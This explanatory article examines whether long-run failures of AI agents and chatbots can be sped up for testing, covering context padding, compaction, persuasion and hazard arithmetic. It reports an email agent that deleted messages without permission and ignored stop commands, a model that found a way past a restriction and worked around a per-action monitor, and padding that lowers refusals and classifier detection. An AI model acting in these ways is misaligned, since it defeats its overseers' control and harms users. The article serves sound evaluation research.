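# Can long-run language-model failures be speed-tested? Context filling, temperature, user pressure and simulated time

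## What does it mean to speed up a long-run failure?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Companies deploy these models as chat assistants, which a person may use daily for months, and as agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. Some failures of these systems appear immediately, but others appear only after hundreds of actions, deep into a conversation, or after weeks of use by the same person. These late failures are hard to test for because one that takes three weeks to appear will not show up in an hour-long test.

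Most tests are short. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that standard agent benchmarks typically run 10 to 20 steps, and it introduces a long variant that runs past 50. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed each agent for at most 20 steps and recorded a run as censored if observation ended before the event of interest occurred. A censored run shows that the event did not occur in 20 steps, but not whether it would occur by step 2,000.

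Engineers test for slow failures in two ways. A soak test keeps a system under sustained load for the whole period of interest. For example, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, loaded four applications written by language models for 50 hours while tracking resource use, response time and throughput. An accelerated life test raises some stress, such as heat, voltage or rate of use, so that units fail sooner, and then converts the result to normal conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the usual conversion in its handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability*: time to failure in normal use equals time to failure under stress multiplied by a constant called the acceleration factor.

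The rule holds only if the stress produces the same failures that normal use would produce, but sooner. ASTM, the standards body, calls the validity of that assumption crucial. Each kind of failure also has its own factor, so NIST advises engineers to separate the kinds before any analysis. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, add that high stress can cause failures that would never occur in use, and they cite a manufacturer that made a costly effort to remove one. They also distinguish qualitative accelerated tests, which look for weaknesses to fix, from quantitative ones, which estimate how often or how soon a known failure will occur. Results from qualitative tests are a very risky basis for predicting normal use.

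The same condition applies to speeding up a language model's failures. A failure is organic if it builds up during ordinary long use, with no stress added by a tester. A stressor is a condition that the tester intensifies to make failures happen sooner, and an artifact is a failure, or a failure rate, that the stressor creates and that ordinary long use would not. The acceleration factor is how many times faster a particular failure arrives under stress than without it. A test that produces many failures may have sped up organic ones, created artifacts, or both, and we can't tell which from the number of failures alone.

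"Accelerated" also has a weaker sense. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, samples the same prompts repeatedly and calls the method accelerated because evidence of unreliability accumulates faster. The method treats each reply as an independent trial and doesn't assume that the model wears out. It can therefore find a failure that affects one reply in five hundred from the first day of use, but not one that depends on the previous five hundred replies, because no reply in the test is generated with earlier replies in its context.

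### Steps, tokens, sessions and days

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it must hold everything the model has to go on, including its instructions and the record of its earlier work. A turn is one exchange with a user, a step is one action by an agent, and a session is a separate working period. Calendar time is the number of days elapsed. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a history outgrows the window, the system must cut it, summarise it or fetch parts of it from outside storage. Replacing a long history with a summary so that the system can continue is called compaction.

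The number of tokens in an agent's context and the number of steps it has taken are different measures of a run's length, and they soon diverge. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to a 200,000-token window, which fills after 100 steps. If compaction then shrinks the history to 10,000 tokens, the step count keeps rising, and any wrong decision from step 40 that was included in the summary remains. Compaction should therefore ease problems caused by a crowded context, but there is no reason to expect it to ease those caused by accumulated mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that exposure to failure can be measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system, and that failure counts without a record of exposure are not rates.

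The choice of clock, such as number of uses or calendar time, matters when someone tries to speed up a failure. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to roughly 10 months if wear depends only on the number of loads. The same calculation works for a toaster only if the tester lets it cool between cycles. Running an agent's daily sessions back to back similarly assumes that nothing relevant happens overnight.

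Testers of language models can use several shortcuts. Padding is filler text added to the context only to make it longer. A prefilled history consists of earlier turns or actions placed in the context as if the tested model had produced them. The history is on-policy if the tested model did produce it, and off-policy if another model or a person wrote it. The difference matters because in an interactive test each input depends on the history so far and the model's latest reply, a feedback loop that Li and colleagues write out formally. In a static test, the transcript is fixed in advance, so the model's replies can't change what comes next. A model that starts from an off-policy history continues from someone else's mistakes instead of the ones it would have made itself.

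Sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the model draws each token. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% at temperature 1, doubling the temperature raises the unlikely one to about 9%, and halving it lowers that token to about 0.01%. User pressure usually comes from a simulated user, a second language model that can push, complain or insist as hard as the tester likes. Simulated time means changing the date given to the model, or telling it that a week has passed between two sessions run a minute apart.

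None of these moves every clock.

| Stressor | Tokens in context | Steps or turns taken by the model | Sessions | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | advances | no change | no change | no change |
| Prefilled history | advances | no change: the model reads them, and does not take them now | no change | no change |
| Higher temperature | no change | no change | no change | no change |
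| Harsher simulated user | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Simulated time | little change | no change | advances, if the tester runs them back to back | only the stated date |

Temperature and user pressure have the emptiest rows in the table because they don't advance any of the clocks. They are meant to make each turn or step more likely to cause a failure. That can be a legitimate way to hasten a failure, as heat is for a circuit, but it rests on a different argument from padding. A tester who uses padding claims to have reached a later point on one clock, while a tester who uses pressure claims that ten minutes of heavy pressure has the same effect as a month of mild pressure.

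### A worked example

Suppose a team runs an agent without added stress and finds that 2% of runs fail within 1,000 steps. With a stressor, 20% fail within 100 steps. That is ten times the failures in a tenth of the steps, so the failure rate per step is roughly 100 times higher.

Calculating the exact figure requires the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard is a constant h, the share of runs still going after n steps is close to e^(−hn). If F is the share that has failed by step n, then h is −ln(1 − F)/n. This gives a hazard of about 0.0000202 per step without stress and 0.00223 with it, a ratio of about 110.

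Now suppose someone reads the transcripts and finds that three quarters of the stressed failures are of a kind that never appeared in the unstressed runs. If both kinds of failure have constant hazards, each kind's share of the failures equals its share of the total hazard. The original kind therefore accounts for a quarter of the total stressed hazard, or about 0.00056, and its acceleration factor is about 28.

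Suppose the team ships a fix that removes the new kind of failure but not the original kind. The stressed hazard drops by three quarters. Anyone who converts the new result with the old factor of 110 will wrongly conclude that failures in ordinary use have fallen from 2% to about 0.5% per 1,000 steps, when the rate is still 2%.

Both factors are also less certain than they look. NIST points out that precision depends on the number of failures observed, so 5 failures among 10 units give a more precise estimate than 2 among 1,000. If the team's 2% came from 100 unstressed runs, it rests on two failures, and the 95% interval for the true rate stretches from about 0.2% to 7%. That uncertainty alone means the overall factor of 110 could be anything from about 30 to about 900. Escobar and Meeker quote a 1991 comment by R. A. Evans that factors of 10 are not unreasonable but that much larger ones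 "tend to be figments of the imagination". This is only a rule of thumb, and the same review works through an electronics example with a factor near 500. But that example relies on a chemical law relating heat to reaction speed and on experience with that failure mechanism. No comparably established law or body of experience yet relates padding or an angry user to the time a language model takes to fail.

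The Weibull model is a common way to relax the assumption of a constant hazard. In this model, the share of runs that have failed by step n is 1 − e^(−(n/s)^k). The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes during a run. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1, and falls if k < 1. With the figures above, the acceleration factor becomes 10 × 11.05^(1/k) for all stressed failures together. If both kinds of failure share one shape, the factor for the original kind alone is 10 × 2.76^(1/k).

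| Behaviour of the hazard | Factor, all stressed failures | Factor, original kind only |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to steps taken (k = 2) | 33 | 17 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 110 | 28 |
| Falls with the square root of steps taken (k = 0.5) | 1,220 | 76 |

So the same test results support a speed-up factor of 17 or of 1,220, depending on how the hazard behaves and which failures count. Both figures assume that stress does not change the shape, which NIST says should hold under true acceleration. If the stressor does change the shape, the speed-up at step 50 differs from the speed-up at step 500, so no single factor exists.

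A more basic difficulty is that the constant-hazard formula fits best when acceleration isn't needed. With a constant hazard, the agent is as likely to fail at step 5 as at step 995, so a team can observe the failure without long runs or stressors by running many short tests and adding up the steps. A failure that builds up has a rising hazard by definition, so ten runs of 100 steps can't replace one of 1,000. Under k = 2, only about 0.02% of unstressed runs fail in their first 100 steps, a tenth of what the constant-hazard formula implies.

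Published success rates do not establish whether the hazard stays constant or declines during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), argued that a constant hazard fitted the results that the evaluation organisation METR had published for agents on tasks of different lengths. His analysis used yet another clock, the minutes that a human would need for the task. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would have a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis in favour of a hazard that declines as a task goes on, but Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish a decline either.

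Differences between tasks can make the average hazard fall even when no individual task's hazard changes. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per step and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1%. The average hazard starts at 0.55%. By step 500, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so almost all the remaining runs are on easy tasks and the average has fallen to 0.11%. Zhao's remedy is to run each task repeatedly. How often two runs of the same task both succeed indicates how much tasks differ, and under stated assumptions, such as independence between runs, this is enough to recover the shape of the hazard over time. There is some evidence that the hazard does change within a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects cases in which one error makes the next more likely.

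### Five checks on a shortcut

Nothing in the arithmetic separates an organic failure from an artifact. Five checks bear on the difference.

The easiest check is to read the failures. Stressed and unstressed runs should make the same kind of mistake and reach it by a similar route. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which a new kind of failure appeared at the most severe setting. The engineers at first kept those data and got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. With language models, there are usually too few unstressed failures to compare against. If a team has only two, a kind that makes up a quarter of all unstressed failures will be absent from both more than half the time (0.75² is 56%). The team would need more unstressed failures before the absence of a particular kind meant much.

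Many testers care less about the failure rate than about which of several models is safest to deploy. They need the stressed test to rank models in the same order as long unstressed runs. It will if the stressor hastens the same failure by the same factor in every model, but if one model is unusually sensitive to the stressor, the order can change even though every failure is genuine. Matching rankings are only modest evidence for the stressed test, because a weak model may come last on any test. If two tests give different rankings, the mismatch alone doesn't show which test is at fault. Broadwater scored models on about 90 safety prompts, first with three samples per prompt at temperature zero and then with deeper sampling at temperatures up to 0.8, and found that models with similar scores on the shallow test could have quite different failure rates on the deep one. The deep test may well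 be the better guide there, but confirming that would require the ranking from long ordinary use.

A stressor's dose-response curve should also lead back to the unstressed failure rate. To check this, the tester applies the stressor at several strengths, plots the failure rate against strength, follows the curve down to zero stress, and compares the result with the rate in unstressed runs. A jump in the curve is a sign of a second kind of failure. Escobar and Meeker reproduce results for an electronic device in which 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C and none of 30 at 10 °C, the temperature of normal use. The low end of the curve matters most, but it has too few failures to measure well. Language-model testers have the same problem, since a failure common enough to measure without stress hardly needs a faster test. The check is most useful for moderately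 common failures, from which a tester may cautiously extrapolate to rarer ones of the same kind.

Isolating the suspected cause requires a matched control, a run that differs from the stressed run only in that cause. For padding, the control might have the same number of tokens but contain real work instead of filler. For a hostile simulated user, it might be an equally long conversation with a polite one. Without such a control, a link between length and failure may have nothing to do with length itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that errors in the studies it collects are not randomly assigned to runs, so task difficulty may explain part of the link between one error and the next. A stressor can also introduce an unintended cause. Pages of filler or a user who never tires may lead to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises, or says, that it is being tested, and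 its behaviour may then be a response to the test.

The most demanding check is to write down a forecast in advance and compare it with real long runs or deployment records. In the worked example, about 5.5% of unstressed runs should have failed by step 2,800 if the hazard is constant, nearly 15% if it rises (k = 2) and about 3% if it falls (k = 0.5). In 200 runs of that length, the expected number of failures would be 11, 29 or 7. That difference is large enough to detect a steeply rising hazard, but hardly enough to tell a constant hazard from a falling one. The check also requires up to 560,000 steps of the slow testing that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

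## Which failures build up when nobody adds stress?

All of those checks compare stressed runs with ordinary long ones, so a tester first needs to know how ordinary long runs fail. It helps to sort these organic failures by what accumulates during the run. An agent that still relies on a mistake from step 12 has a different problem from one whose instructions were lost in a summary, and the two problems build up at different rates, even if both agents eventually delete the wrong file.

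| What accumulates | Clock | What a faithful stress test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in dependent steps | Steps that build on earlier steps | Late mistakes that trace back to an early one, in runs that often look healthy at the end |
| The model's own earlier outputs | Steps or turns the model took itself and can still read | A shrinking range of actions, which continues despite bad results |
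| Losses in summaries | Number of compactions | Obedience before a compaction and violation after it |
| Attempts to get past an obstacle | Attempts, which are only some of the steps | Many blocked attempts before one that succeeds |
| Adaptation between user and model | Turns with the same user, and sessions if the system keeps a memory | Gradual change on both sides, which a fresh chat partly undoes |

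A single incident can involve several of these.

### Errors in dependent steps

If an agent misidentifies a program's database at step 12, its next thirty edits may all be sensible given that belief and still be wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens, using 2,518 agent runs in software repair, computer use and biological data analysis. In the software repair and computer use runs, every step is labelled correct or incorrect. A step counts as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path to a solution.

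In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

That is a large jump, but it doesn't by itself mean that runs get steadily worse. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, the software figures would give streaks of errors lasting 1.7 steps on average, and the share of wrong steps would level off near 5% within the first ten steps. For computer use it would level off near 11%. A run of 3,000 steps would then have about the same error rate per step as a run of 30. Failures build up over hundreds of steps only if errors directly affect more than the next step.

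Rahman and colleagues have some evidence that mistakes can cause others much later in a run. They used a language model to sort mistakes into new ones and ones caused by earlier mistakes, and the share of new ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a mistake at step 2 has almost no earlier mistakes that could have caused it. The sorting is also uncertain, since two judge models agreed only moderately. Task difficulty may again explain part of the link between one wrong step and the next.

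Feedback from the environment strongly affects whether an early error survives. In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. A stress test therefore has to give the agent the same feedback it would get in ordinary use. If the tester removes automatic checks to save time, errors will accumulate faster than in ordinary use, and the extra failures will be artifacts of the test.

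In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so checking only the final step would miss most failures. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, so a test that plants one decisive error and watches what follows would imitate little more than half of these failures. The software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps and none exceeded 200, so we can only extrapolate how errors behave by step 2,000.

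### The model's own earlier outputs

A model rereads its own earlier replies each time it writes a new one, and it may continue a pattern simply because the pattern is there. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in-context locking for agents that keep their first assumptions and habits as a run goes on. In its benchmark, agents experiment in artificial worlds to work out the hidden rules. In one world, the agent moves around a grid where five letters change its score or energy in unexplained ways. Standard runs average more than 60 tool calls (requests to use a program or take an action), and runs in the longest setting average more than 400.

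Luo and colleagues also tracked token entropy for one model, GLM-4.5. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when one of the two has a 99% probability. The median entropy fell during a run in all three worlds, which they take as a sign of locking. It rose near the end, which they attribute to the model writing its final answer.

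Entropy would also fall if an agent had correctly worked out the rules, or if its tool calls were repetitive and therefore easy to predict, whether or not its plan was good. Falling entropy is therefore evidence of locking only when the results are also poor. They were poor in the grid world, where each correctly identified rule earns 20 points. GLM-4.5 averaged 7.30 points with 125 steps and 6.56 with 150, so the extra steps didn't help it escape its early mistakes.

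Scores improved when Luo and colleagues cleared the conversation history as it approached the context limit and had the agent continue from its own notes. This suggests that the history was part of the problem. But clearing it also shortened the context, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the model's own past behaviour and how much came from the shorter length.

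*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple 100-step control tasks, such as keeping a randomly drifting quantity near a target. In many runs the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. In some runs they repeated their own past actions regardless of the consequences, and in others they kept increasing one quantity long after it had passed its target. The context window was far from full when these failures began, so lack of space can't be the cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect self-imitation, but they inferred this from reading the logs and did not test it by altering the history.

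If they are right, locking builds up with the number of actions that the model has taken and can still see. Padding doesn't increase that number. Compaction could reset it by removing the repeated actions, although a summary that recorded a wrong assumption as an established fact might make the locking worse. Newer models have superseded all of those tested here, and neither study shows how strongly current models lock.

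An agent can also melt down, which Khanal, Tao and Zhou describe in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to loops, contradictions and invented tool results. They ran 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. The tasks would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours. On the longest tasks, they detected a meltdown in 19% of runs for DeepSeek V3 (at a median of step 17), 13% for MiniMax M2.5 (step 24), 4% for Kimi K2.5 (step 15) and 0% for the other seven models.

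These rates depend heavily on how the detector works. It calculates the entropy of the agent's choice of tools over the last five calls, and reports a meltdown if this entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls can exceed that threshold only if they include at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and then searches the web for an error message has used four different tools and may have done nothing wrong. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly scores zero, even though looping is part of the definition of a meltdown. The software running the agents also stopped any run that repeated an identical call three times within six steps.

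So the measured rates probably mix real collapses with varied but competent work. That would help explain why DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, which were among the best performers on the longest tasks, also had the most flagged meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues instead propose that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. Reading a sample of the flagged runs would help decide between the two explanations.

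*Beyond pass@1* reports a rise in tool-call entropy, which reflects how varied the model's recent tool use is. *UltraHorizon* reports a fall in token entropy, which reflects how unsure the model is about its next token. Both can happen at once, because a model can be almost certain of every token while it jumps from tool to tool. A stress test that claims to reproduce either pattern has to use the same measure as the original paper.

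It is also unclear whether these meltdowns build up with the number of steps. DeepSeek V3's meltdown rate was 4% on the shortest tasks, 10% and 5% on the two middle lengths, and 19% on the longest. Half of its detected meltdowns on the longest tasks had begun by step 17, which is within the length of an ordinary short benchmark. Reproducing them may depend more on the size of the task than on the length of the run. The study included no proprietary models, and newer models have since replaced all ten that it tested.

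### Summaries that lose instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer to stop it there.

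Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, adds that the test inbox had worked for weeks. Goldman writes that the agents deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The explanation that the agent lost an instruction rests on Yue's own account. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it continued, because Yue's messages telling it to stop came after the deletions had begun.

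Yue had tested for weeks on a small inbox, but it apparently never filled the context enough to cause a compaction, so the testing couldn't have exposed this failure. An afternoon with a large inbox would have been a better test than another month with the small one.

If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has slightly less than an even chance of surviving 14. The risk per compaction is constant here, but to a user who counts days, the failure seems sudden after a long period of good behaviour. In practice, the risk may change from one compaction to the next, because later summaries are summaries of summaries.

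This kind of failure is unusually easy to recognize. The agent follows a rule until a compaction, the new summary omits or weakens the rule, and the agent then breaks it. A tester can check the cause by restoring the rule's original wording in the summary and rerunning the same steps. If the violations stop, the change in the summary caused them. If they continue, the agent is neglecting an instruction it can still read, which would need a different fix.

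### Repeated attempts that find a weakness

The fullest account of long-run failures from a developer is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It concerns an internal general-purpose model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

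The company attributes many of the problems to persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their closed environment, but the new model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it spent about an hour looking for a way past a restriction, found one, and acted outside the limits set for it. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, it worked around a check that examined one action at a time. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but a person who saw the whole sequence would not have approved the result.

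A more persistent model can fail more often even if it is no better at finding weaknesses. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past a restriction, a model that stops after 3 attempts gets past it about 1.5% of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts gets past it about 63% of the time. An evaluation that ends after a few attempts would give both models nearly the same score.

This failure builds up with the number of attempts to get past an obstacle, and most steps in a run aren't attempts. An agent could take 10,000 steps without meeting an obstacle and be no closer to this kind of failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, testers could estimate that chance from many short runs that start at the obstacle. But a model may learn from each blocked attempt, making the next one more likely to succeed, and short runs that start afresh would lose that learning. OpenAI's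 account doesn't establish which of these happened. A faithful test would have to include a series of blocked attempts and, if the model learns from them, later attempts that build on the earlier ones. It would also need to measure how long the model persists before giving up.

Before it restored access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long agent runs, and it trained the model specifically on this before restoring access. The company says the resulting model stayed aligned through longer runs. It doesn't specify whether the instructions were no longer in the context or were still there but had less effect, so it's unclear whether the finding involves the kind of loss that Yue reported.

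OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

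OpenAI's account is good evidence that long-running models can fail in ways that a developer's existing tests miss, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. OpenAI published no count of runs, attempts or hours, so outsiders can't calculate a hazard, let alone an acceleration factor. Its most relevant claim for stress testing is that improvements on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. If that holds up, it is the kind of link between test results and deployment that an accelerated test needs, but OpenAI gave no figures for it. Evaluations built from past incidents are also best at finding failures that someone has already seen.

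### Adaptation between user and model

Chat assistants have a different long-run problem, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 when it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes this company post. In OpenAI's example, when someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT might correctly direct them to a crisis line, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

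OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates meant to help the model notice risk that emerges over time. Several messages that seem harmless one by one can together be a warning sign, and a model may miss it even if its safeguards haven't weakened at all. A stress test has to distinguish this failure from the related problem of weakening safeguards, because it depends on a particular sequence of messages, which could be fairly short, rather than on a long conversation.

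Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how a model's stated positions change as material builds up in its context. They asked each model the same questions before and after an activity. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts by political writers and figures. When models did their own web research on such topics, shifts were less common, ranging from 1.7% of cases for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

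The debate result is the most striking, but it isn't clearly organic because the other model was told to win the argument, which makes it a stressor as defined here. GPT-5 moved far less during reading and research, which are closer to ordinary use. The 54.7% from the debate therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how far a model drifts in everyday work.

Geng and colleagues also found that models' stated positions and behaviour changed at different speeds. They had one model try to persuade GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet for 2 to 10 rounds. Stated positions shifted early and then levelled off, while behaviour, measured by choices that implied a position, kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test that only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss much of the change in its behaviour.

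The effect of reading also depended on the text's politics. Conservative books generally shifted the models further as they read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while progressive books usually shifted them early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction. Masking the sentences most relevant to each question made little consistent difference. Across a small set of questions, Grok 4's shift after conservative reading was 90% with the full text and between 83% and 90% with up to 200 of those sentences masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of the material matters more than particular facts. They measured the shifts immediately after the reading, so their results don't show how long a shift lasts or what happens as stored memories decay over many sessions. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

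None of these experiments includes a human user, so they cannot test mutual adaptation. *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), a co-author's summary, mentions users who found that models became overly agreeable after long interactions, but it cites an online discussion for this, not a measurement. Over several months, a user may also change, learning which phrasing gets the answer they want, confiding more, or no longer checking the replies. Time would then have to be measured in the person's days and weeks as well as in turns.

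A tester can check how much the history matters by resending the message that led to a bad reply, this time in a fresh chat. If the new reply is acceptable, something in the earlier conversation contributed to the failure. If the reply is still bad, the message may be one that the user would never have written on the first day. A short test would then produce the failure immediately, but only if the tester knew what the user had learned to ask over months of use.

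## Does filling the context with extra text reproduce them?

Padding is the easiest way to give a model a long context. A tester can add 100,000 tokens of fiction in a second, while an agent might need to work for an hour to produce that many. But an agent with a padded context is still at the first step of its task.

The context window also limits how many steps padding can skip. The agent in the earlier example filled its 200,000-token window after 100 steps, so padding can skip at most 100. By step 2,000 the agent has gone through many compactions, and its context may be no fuller than it was at step 90.

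Within a single context window, padding can reproduce two effects of a long run. The instructions become a smaller share of what the model reads, which is called dilution, and they are further from the point where the model writes its next token. Padding can't reproduce effects that depend on what the model has done, because it contains no earlier wrong diagnosis for later steps to build on, no habits to copy and no blocked attempts to learn from.

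Padding can force a compaction, but probably an unrealistic one, because a summary of one instruction and 100,000 tokens of fiction has little to keep besides the instruction. In real runs, compaction discards some of the agent's work. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which nearly all the full summaries failed and agents repeated finished work, which lengthened the average run from 22 turns to 30. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also reports lower pass rates when agents must compress their history into a smaller window.

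### Length, distance and dilution

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long context harms a model's performance even when it can find all the information it needs. They split short problems into the evidence and the question and put filler between them. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite both parts word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%.

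The essays may have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues also tried masking, which stops the model from attending to the filler. This left only the evidence and the question, 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97% to 47%, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. The distance between the evidence and the question can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B when they put 30,000 spaces in front of the problem and kept the evidence next to the question.

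Extra length harmed larger commercial models much less. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem. On the maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained about 6. The experiment shows that length alone can do harm, but newer models have replaced all those tested, so testers have to measure the size of the effect for each model.

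Diluting unsafe text with filler can reduce detection more than added length alone does. *LongGuard* (2026) tests safety classifiers, which are models that flag unsafe text. When harmless filler extended the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe text was repeated to reach the same length, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. This drop is about a third as large, which suggests that most of the first drop occurred because the unsafe text made up less of the input.

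Ordinary agent work can also dilute the signs that a request is harmful. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studies models that read text and images and can call tools. In one example, a model refused a request when it had no tools, but when given tools it made five calls and then explained how to disable a door lock. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures to refuse. This supports dilution as a cause, although repeating the request may also prompt the model to reconsider it.

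Five tool calls is a very short run, so testing this dilution doesn't require speeding anything up. For longer runs, the filler has to dilute the instructions about as much as real work would. Some agent software restates the task at every step. A block of fiction that never mentions the task would dilute the instructions more than real work does there, and any additional failures would be artifacts of the filler.

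### Padding and refusals

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents carry out harmful multi-step requests using simulated tools. They chose its easiest tasks, which name the first tool to call and spell out the steps, so that poor planning wouldn't explain the failures. The padding was 1,000 to 200,000 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, unrelated fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's subject or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results with random tokens placed after the task.

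| Model | Stated window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Falls from 80% to 40% | Rises from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Falls to zero, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Falls from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Falls by about 10 points | Dips slightly, then jumps near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, where testing stopped | Stays very high |

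The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. Its abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text says the rate halved.

At that length the agent also scored zero on harmless tasks, so neither figure clearly shows that refusing less made it more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are just as hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and the model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 even though its task performance kept falling. Refusal rates therefore need to be read alongside scores on harmless tasks.

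The kind of filler affected performance, not just its length. GPT-4.1-nano scored best with fiction, then with Wikipedia articles, then with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Performance also fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Padding after the task is more realistic for an ordinary agent run, where the work follows the task, while padding before it better matches a chat assistant that receives a new request after a long conversation.

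*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) uses "refusal" differently, to mean declining to answer a factual question. The study, which has not been peer reviewed, gave five models passages from an invented encyclopedia of star systems, guilds and creatures. The longest version was nominally 512,000 tokens. Some questions contained a false premise, such as the wrong width for a star, and others asked for facts that the text never gave. The table shows how often three of the models declined to answer the false-premise questions.

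| Nominal length | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 16,000 | 14% | 6% | 0% |
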